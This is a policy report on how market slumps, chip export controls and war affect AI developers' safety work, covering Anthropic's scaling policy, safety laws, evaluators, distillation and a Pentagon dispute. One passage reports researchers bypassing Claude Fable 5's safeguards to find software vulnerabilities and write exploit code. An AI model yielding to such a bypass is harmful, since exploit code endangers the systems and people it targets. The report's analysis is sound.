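A promise of a fixed amount of compute, if kept, would protect safety research better in a slump than in a boom. If a developer with 100,000 chips reserved 10,000 for safety and then lost half of its chips, safety's share would double to 20%. If it had instead promised 10% of its chips, safety would have 5,000. But neither promise offers much protection if executives can change the allocation every three months and nobody outside the company can check it.

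### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic originally promised in the policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

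Rivalry was therefore the main stated cause, but Williams and Freund report a second in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive protections or even a pause. That incentive would have been stronger for a developer short of cash.

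Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round that same month, but cost still mattered because it had concluded that some protections would be too expensive to adopt alone. For example, it changed its commitment to security strong enough to stop a powerful government from stealing its models into a recommendation for the whole industry.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, a footnote let it do so if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without similar protections. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They were critical of the new policy at first, but came to think that an honest account of what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it probably wouldn't keep. Anthropic didn't weaken the protections it already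 had.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still promises delays in two situations, both involving AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will wait until its own are as good.

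A shock could determine whether these promises apply. If a crash ruined Anthropic's rivals, Anthropic could be clearly in the lead and obliged to be more careful, but if the crash left a careless rival close behind, Anthropic would be free to continue. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to pause.

None of this protects a budget. The policy makes one official responsible for ensuring safety work gets "sufficient resources", but Anthropic decides what is sufficient. The company also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. According to its log of policy changes, it had met two of them by April 2026, by launching its ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping more data could improve its safeguards. Launching a project doesn't guarantee that it will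 keep its funding in a crisis. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would be harder to abandon quietly.

### Could shareholders demand cuts?

mhdempsey argues that once developers sell shares to the public, pressure for growth will overwhelm voluntary safety commitments. The essay makes a possible exception for Google, because a serious AI accident could strengthen the political case for breaking the company up.

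Anthropic's structure gives ordinary shareholders little direct power. According to its registration statement, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can appoint a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated purpose, responsible AI development, against profit.

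Anthropic's founders could protect safety research from impatient investors if they wanted to. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But the founders' votes would matter less if Anthropic had to sell new shares in a crisis, because investors could refuse to buy them until it cut spending they considered wasteful.

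### When do customers pay for safety?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing companies. For example, travel agencies might use its model in their chatbots. The chatbots lower the agencies' costs, but an agency loses money if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice.

The developer can pay for safety training that helps every agency, and each agency can pay for more of its own. An agency's cost of serving a customer is

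a + b/S^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, S is the amount of safety training data, b is the extra cost of accidents when S is 1, and β is how quickly more data reduces that cost. The amount of data that is most profitable for an agency is

S = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ (lambda) is the price of data, and A is how much the agency's profits suffer when its costs rise. A is proportional to the size of the market, because an agency with more customers has more to lose from each flaw. If the developer provides less data than an agency wants, the agency adds the rest.

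Tsoy doesn't model a downturn, but the formula implies its effects. Suppose β is 0.5, each agency wants 100 units of data, and the developer's training is worth 40 units to each, so each agency adds 60. If the market halves, each agency wants only 63 units and adds 23. The developer still provides 40, because each of those units still saves every agency from buying one. Accidents become 26% more frequent for a given amount of use, but use halves, so total accidents fall by 37%. If the developer had been doing all the safety training itself, it would cut back too.

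Competition between agencies encourages safety, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Tsoy found that agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximize the whole industry's profit. The developer may spend less than that profit-maximizing amount, because it shares the benefit with the agencies. If extra training would cost the developer $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each, the group would gain $4 million. But if the developer could recover only half of the savings through higher fees, it would lose $1 million and wouldn't do the training.

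In the model, developers invest less in safety when customers pay by usage than when they pay a flat subscription. Each extra dollar of usage fees raises an agency's cost of serving its own customers and so loses it some business, which makes it resist higher fees more strongly than it would resist a flat subscription. The businesses behind about 80% of Anthropic's revenue pay by usage.

The model's main condition is that AI isn't disruptive, meaning that the savings from AI and the cost of its accidents are both small enough that no customer can use it to drive competitors out of business. This is a poor description of the AI that frontier developers hope to build, though it may be reasonable for a travel agency's chatbot today. The main version also has only one developer, identical customers and no direct penalty for the developer when accidents happen, although Tsoy reports similar results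 when the developer is liable.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Customers may pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass them, but most victims of a catastrophe wouldn't be customers, so customer demand does little to protect long-term safety research, even in a boom.

### What does the law require?

A legal minimum matters most when companies want to spend less. In the travel agency example, a rule requiring 80 units of safety data would have no effect in the boom, when agencies already want 100. In the slump, each agency would have to add 40 units instead of 23. Tsoy warns that a very strict rule could make AI unprofitable and drive the developer out of the market. That danger would be greater in a slump.

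Existing laws for frontier developers mostly require plans, reports and audits. According to Williams and Freund, the rules in California, New York and the European Union built on frameworks like Anthropic's.

| Law | Main duties for large frontier developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
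| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

None of these laws sets a minimum safety budget. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks them to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate staff, money and compute, but it doesn't specify amounts. A developer could dismiss most of its researchers who work on long-term safety and still obey all four laws.

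The penalties also differ greatly. New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. It can also restrict a model's sale, which a developer short of revenue would fear even more than a fine.

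These duties would still apply if share prices fell or a developer was losing money, but governments can weaken them. The EU has already postponed its rules for AI in high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for frontier models are separate, but a government worried about losing its AI industry could postpone them too.

### Evaluators inside the developers

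Outside evaluators could make hidden cuts easier to detect. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, which measures AI time horizons, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

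Hosting evaluators costs a developer little compared with training a model, so removing them would save almost nothing. A developer might still want to remove them if they were about to report that it had cut safety tests or released a model too early. Hosting them is voluntary, but ending the arrangement would attract attention. That gives the evaluators some protection, though a company close to bankruptcy might accept the bad publicity.

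Evaluators can also run out of money. METR is a nonprofit that depends on donations, while Goodfire is a start-up funded by venture capital and could lose that funding in the same crash as the developer it inspects. Anthropic says it won't have its risk reports reviewed by organisations that have a financial interest in the company or whose success depends entirely on working with AI developers. This makes the reviewers more independent, but they also need money from elsewhere.

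### What happens when donors lose their money?

Independent safety groups get much of their money from a few rich donors, and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed what can happen when one of them fails. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, began making grants in February 2022 and by September had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes. In November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promises.

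Some organisations also had to return money from FTX. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism groups, agreed to repay about $27 million, everything FTX had given it in 2022.

Other donors helped some of the affected groups but couldn't easily replace FTX. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, paused most new commitments in that area while it decided how much more selective to be. Its money came mainly from a Facebook fortune, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, had lost more than half its market value that year.

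FTX failed because of fraud as well as falling cryptocurrency prices, and a crash alone wouldn't usually force charities to return old grants. But a crash in AI shares could hit several safety donors at once. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is presumably in Anthropic shares. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Jaan Tallinn, another large funder of AI safety, both invested early in Anthropic.

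Suppose a donor has $10 billion in AI shares and gives 4% of their value each year to independent safety groups. If the shares fell 75%, annual donations would drop from $400 million to $100 million, just as developers were laying off safety researchers whom those groups might otherwise hire. If the donor had sold $1 billion of shares before the crash and set the money aside, it could have funded grants of $400 million a year for two and a half years.

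## Do export controls slow the race or intensify it?

Governments usually impose export controls to keep another country behind. American controls on chips have probably slowed Chinese AI developers, but by less than the shortage of chips would suggest, because the developers have found ways around part of it. There is little sign that the controls have made American developers more careful, since each still has American rivals close behind.

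### Four years of chip rules

The United States has loosened its controls several times as well as tightening them.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment to make them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Adds slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Adds advanced memory chips and more chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
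| January 2025 | Announces the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Considers each application to sell the more powerful H200, with a 25% tariff | Looser |
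| November 2026 | Restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The latest rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American. The rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

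Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s, in one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

### How many chips can Chinese developers get?

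For much of 2026, the Chinese government restricted the supply of Nvidia chips at least as much as the American government did. The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July.

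Beijing approved the first H200 deliveries in August. Each company's American license reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

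So part of China's chip shortage is Beijing's own choice, made to give Chinese chipmakers more customers. American controls still matter because they keep out Nvidia's newer chips altogether.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. American rules mostly controlled where chips went, so a Chinese developer could train a model over the internet using chips in a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which administers the controls, said the November rule should stop companies from getting around them this way. The rule made it harder for Chinese companies to use chips abroad, three months after Beijing had pushed them to keep their H200s there.

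Smuggling is another source of AI chips for China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes mainly from court cases, news reports and sellers' advertisements. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that American lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and the possible diversion of Nvidia chips.

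### Getting more from fewer chips

A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips for about $5.6 million, excluding the cost of earlier experiments. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell to China for about a year. V3 therefore isn't evidence of what DeepSeek could do under the tighter rules that followed.

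DeepSeek and other Chinese developers save compute by designing models so that only a small part of the model runs at a time. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June 2026, has about 744 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) but uses only 40 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). This takes roughly a nineteenth of the computation that a model of the same size would need if it used all its parameters.

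American developers can use the same methods, however, and they have more chips. More efficient methods therefore narrow the gap only until the leaders adopt them too.

Z.ai also reduced its dependence on American chips. It has been on the US trade blacklist since January 2025, and says it trained its GLM-5 models on about 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B processors and no Nvidia hardware. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (Tom's Hardware) calls this a failure of the controls, but also describes how far Huawei's hardware lags. When running a trained model, Huawei's newer 910C has about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations projects that by 2027 the best American chips could be more than 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best.

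A developer can make up for slow chips by using more of them, but that takes more electricity and chipmaking capacity. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are six times as many chips as Z.ai says it used, and each is faster. Chinese chips can evidently train a strong model, but China probably can't yet make enough of them to match American developers' experiments and also serve its own customers.

### Learning from American models

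Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, because a developer needs only access to the stronger model. Distillation lets the developer skip some of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer went through.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The companies allegedly used fake accounts and resellers to hide where their requests came from, and switched to another route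 when one closed.

CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing only that the government was probably aware of the campaigns.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. Its main arguments, as reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), were that distillation is a common and neutral technique, that American companies have distilled Chinese models too, and that the United States wants to keep a monopoly on computing power. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese companies, but said it was willing to hold constructive talks on AI.

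The two governments disagree mainly about whether distillation is legitimate, and the ministry didn't deny that Chinese companies do it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how Chinese developers use American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the lack of chips. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

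The second view seems more likely, because distillation supplies only a small part of a model's training data. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting almost 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 58 billion, about 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. Those tokens are far more useful than average because they contain worked solutions to hard problems, but the developer still needs chips to train on the other 99.6% and to run its own experiments.

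A developer that depends on distillation also has trouble getting ahead of the model it copies. In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued that distilled abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The three agencies suggest that American developers secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Innocent customers would sometimes get worse answers too.

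### How far behind are Chinese models?

DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models. Its V4 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were three to four months old by mid-June, as Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and American models depends on the test and on which American model is compared. GLM-5.2 scored 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 58.6. It scored 81 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 85. The gap was wider on AA-Briefcase, which imitates office projects lasting several weeks and gives models Elo ratings like those of chess players. Claude Fable 5 had 1,587, Opus 4.8 had 1,356 and GLM-5.2 had 1,266. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 4.8 would beat GLM-5.2 on about 63% of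 tasks, and Fable 5 would beat it on about 86%.

Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said in June that the company could match Fable 5 before the first quarter of 2027, according to The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic OpenAI*. That would put Z.ai roughly half a year behind.

A steady lag in months becomes a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up. When AI time horizons doubled every seven months, a model six months behind could do tasks about 55% as long as the leader's. At METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, it could do tasks only 32% as long. Chinese developers may therefore be staying the same number of months behind while the difference in what their models can do grows.

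Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. Chinese developers also have much less money than American ones, and would probably be behind even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

### What blocked trade does to companies

Studies suggest that earlier restrictions hurt the countries on both sides. The New York Fed paper *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end their relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls didn't cover. The paper found no evidence that the suppliers replaced them with customers at home or in friendly countries. Together, the suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and borrowing from banks fell.

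Nvidia may be better placed than those suppliers, because American developers want more chips than they can get. If a factory can make chips for American buyers instead of Chinese ones, controls could speed up the leading American developers as well as slow their Chinese followers. Nvidia has still lost a large market. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November, argued that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the country, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

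Controls also encourage the target country to develop its own technology, but China was already doing this. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patents from both countries to measure how much each relied on the other's inventions. China's dependence on American technology rose in the 2000s and fell in the 2010s, before the chip controls began. Some of the progress that people attribute to the controls would probably have happened without them.

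The best evidence that blocked trade can build an industry comes from the Napoleonic Wars. From 1806 Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of Europe. Smugglers still brought in British cotton yarn, but by longer routes through the south, so northern France became much better protected from British competition than southern France. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) found that the better-protected regions expanded mechanised spinning more. They kept their advantage in spinning after the wars and had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the 19th century.

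Chinese chipmakers resemble the French spinners because controls on Nvidia and Beijing's own import limits protect them from a stronger foreign competitor. But they are in a harder position than the spinners, who could get the machines they needed, because American controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Chinese AI developers are more like the French weavers, who had to pay more for yarn.

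The controls could therefore slow Chinese developers for several years and leave them with a stronger domestic supplier afterwards. People who expect AI to surpass human experts by about 2030 have reason to care mostly about the slowdown, but the stronger supplier could matter more if that takes until 2040.

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the American government used export controls against an American developer, Anthropic. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

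The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could do the same, including one from a Chinese developer. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

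Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Chinese developers quickly took advantage of its absence. Z.ai began releasing GLM-5.2 on June 13 and soon made it free to download. Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% the following Monday, and the company publicly contrasted its open model with American ones that could suddenly become unavailable. The Chinese security company 360 announced a tool that it compared to Mythos.

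*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, measured the change on the OpenRouter marketplace.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | Anthropic | Z.ai | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| June 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% | 7.3% |

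The blog post emphasises that Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points from its peak. But about half of that fall reversed the rise in the week Fable 5 came out, and DeepSeek's share fell by more over the month. GLM-5.2 was also new, cheap and good at coding, so it would have attracted users anyway. OpenRouter's customers can change models in minutes, while large companies usually take months.

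OpenAI had less freedom to take advantage of Fable 5's withdrawal. The withdrawal left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the best model available to the public, according to The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*. But when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 on June 26, the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. After the wider release in July, OpenAI temporarily removed one of its usage limits. Willison (2026), a software developer, thought OpenAI was winning users because people couldn't be sure of keeping Fable 5.

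All this is evidence that competition for customers sped up, but not that research did. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, and a ban of less than three weeks was too short to change anyone's next training run. There are also no reports that a rival skipped safety tests to exploit the gap.

The order led Anthropic to do more safety work, at least of the kind needed for release. The company promised round-the-clock monitoring of reports about ways around its safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. A developer that could lose its best product three days after launch has good reason to test its safeguards earlier. But the order doesn't give it a new reason to fund long-term alignment research, since that research wouldn't have prevented the order.

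### A voluntary framework that can be hard to refuse

An executive order of June 2 had already called for a voluntary framework for checking models before release, under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days early. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, argued in October that the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI had created one in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to disclose how the framework worked, according to The Information.

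Both developers have cooperated but want clearer rules. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says that government control over access shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them.

A 30-day review would slow releases much more than research. The public would always have slightly older models. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 21% in a month. Developers could keep using the new model to build the next one during the review. Chinese developers would have to wait another month to distill it, but their own newest models would also look a month closer to the best American models available.

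That appearance could matter politically. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, called GLM-5.2 "just a tick below Opus 4.8" and argued that America couldn't risk slowing its companies down. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky raised a different concern, calling the government's intervention "hugely bearish" for AI companies in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). If he is right, developers would find it harder to raise money, and would have less to gain from having the best model because they couldn't be sure of selling it. Both effects would tend to slow the race.

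### Does a bigger lead make anyone more careful?

Supporters of chip controls often argue that a developer with a comfortable lead has time to work on safety. If China were two years behind instead of six months, American developers could delay a dangerous model for a year and still be ahead. Similarly, Anthropic promises in its policy to hold back certain very powerful models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

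But American competitors count under the promise too. Controls could put every Chinese developer years behind and still leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within months of one another. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, told Axios that American developers constantly leapfrog each other. In Jensen and colleagues' model, making one developer's chips more expensive improves safety only if its rival gains a very large advantage, and in an industry with several leaders, no developer is close to having one.

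A wide national lead would help more if the American government used it to slow all its developers together. Officials could then require longer tests without worrying that China would overtake. So far they have mostly talked about preserving the lead rather than using it to slow development.

Critics of export controls think the controls intensify the race by strengthening China's determination, making cooperation harder and giving Americans an argument for moving faster. Beijing's refusal to admit hundreds of thousands of approved Nvidia chips is good evidence of that determination, although China already wanted self-sufficiency before 2022. The evidence on cooperation is mixed, since China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and offered talks in the same statement.

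Sacks argued for speed by citing the closeness of Chinese models as a reason not to restrain American ones. His argument is awkward for both supporters and opponents of chip controls. A wider American lead would have weakened it, as supporters would expect, but after four years of controls the lead was still narrow enough for him to make it.

Comparing what developers did after each change in the rules could provide better evidence. If a wider lead makes American developers more careful, they should spend longer testing finished models, or give more compute to safety, after tighter controls set China back, and do the reverse after controls are loosened. If controls mainly provoke China, its spending on domestic chips should rise faster after each tightening than before, and its officials should cancel or delay talks. Developers don't publish most of these figures, but the evaluators now working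 inside Anthropic and OpenAI could record how long the tests take.

The November rule could help answer this question, because Chinese companies could lose much of their rented compute from February 2027. If their models then fall further behind, distillation and efficiency gains aren't fully making up for their shortage of chips. If American developers still release models as quickly as before, a bigger lead over China isn't enough to make them slow down.

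## Does war, or the threat of it, speed AI developers up?

War makes governments want more AI sooner, but it can also cut off the chips, energy and money that developers need. The 2026 war on Iran increased military demand and pressured developers to drop limits on military use, while disrupted supplies barely slowed the race. A blockade of Taiwan could slow it a great deal, because Taiwan makes nearly all the chips that train frontier models.

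### What past wars did to research

In the Second World War, the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) spent about half a billion dollars on more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies to work on radar, medicines and weapons. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced the inventions it funded and found that the money helped create technology clusters across the country. These places had more high-tech companies and jobs until at least the 1970s.

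In another paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against applying the wartime example too freely. One difference is that OSRD could recruit thousands of scientists from other work, while frontier developers already employ most of the leading AI researchers and use nearly all the chips they can get. Extra government money might therefore mostly raise salaries and chip prices.

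War can also make industry less efficient. The economic historian Alexander Field found that American manufacturing productivity fell between 1941 and 1948, partly because factories had to switch to unfamiliar products and cope with shortages.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that defence research increased private research, although the two could compete for the same people. In data on industries in OECD countries and on French companies, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5–6% more privately funded research in the same industry or company. Governments might fund industries that are already promising, so the paper used changes in defence research budgets to estimate the effect, because these depend more on politics and threats than on an industry's prospects.

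If the government spends $10 billion on research in an industry and companies spend $30 billion, an extra $1 billion from the government would lead companies to spend about $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion more. The same percentages give absurd results for AI, where the government's share is tiny. If the government spent $1 billion and companies spent $100 billion, they would imply that an extra $100 million from the government leads companies to spend at least $5 billion more. The finding is good evidence that defence money doesn't usually crowd out private research, but not that a few military contracts would transform AI spending.

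Moretti and colleagues also found that more government research in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. An American military programme could therefore speed up Chinese developers too, even if it was meant to outpace them.

### What happens to precautions

On July 17, 1944, an explosion killed 320 people at Port Chicago, a naval base in California where sailors were loading ammunition for the Pacific war. Officers had set a target of ten tons per hatch per hour and posted each team's results on a blackboard, and some officers bet on which team would win. Most of the loaders were Black sailors whom the Navy had never trained to handle explosives. Investigators couldn't establish what set off the explosion, so nobody can show that the contest caused it, but the Navy had plainly put speed ahead of training.

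Wartime urgency didn't always have this effect. The chemical company DuPont built the first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, with 2,004 fuel tubes, although physicists thought 1,500 would be enough and some complained that the extra work was a waste of time. When the reactor started in September 1944, it unexpectedly shut down because one of its waste products was absorbing neutrons. Loading fuel into the extra tubes solved the problem.

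The spare tubes helped DuPont deliver plutonium, whereas training ammunition loaders would have slowed deliveries unless it prevented an accident. A wartime AI developer might similarly keep testing whether its models work reliably for the military but cut research on dangers that wouldn't affect the next delivery.

### AI in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, a military system built with Palantir's software, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

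Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. It is plausible that he didn't know, because Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks its models. Anthropic can write limits into a contract but has no technical way to enforce them.

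The strike doesn't show that developers had rushed the models. If AI contributed, the problem may have been old data or officers who checked too little. Choosing 1,000 targets in a day leaves less time to check each one, however good the model is.

Outsiders also know little about the conditions attached to military use of AI. In her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had expanded its use of AI, including in Iran, without releasing meaningful information about safeguards in its contracts.

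### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already working closely with the American military when the dispute began. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

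That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law hadn't anticipated how much surveillance AI would make possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

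Anthropic refused, and on February 27, the day before the war began, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply chain risk on March 3, but the next day a senior official was still sending Anthropic draft contract terms and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

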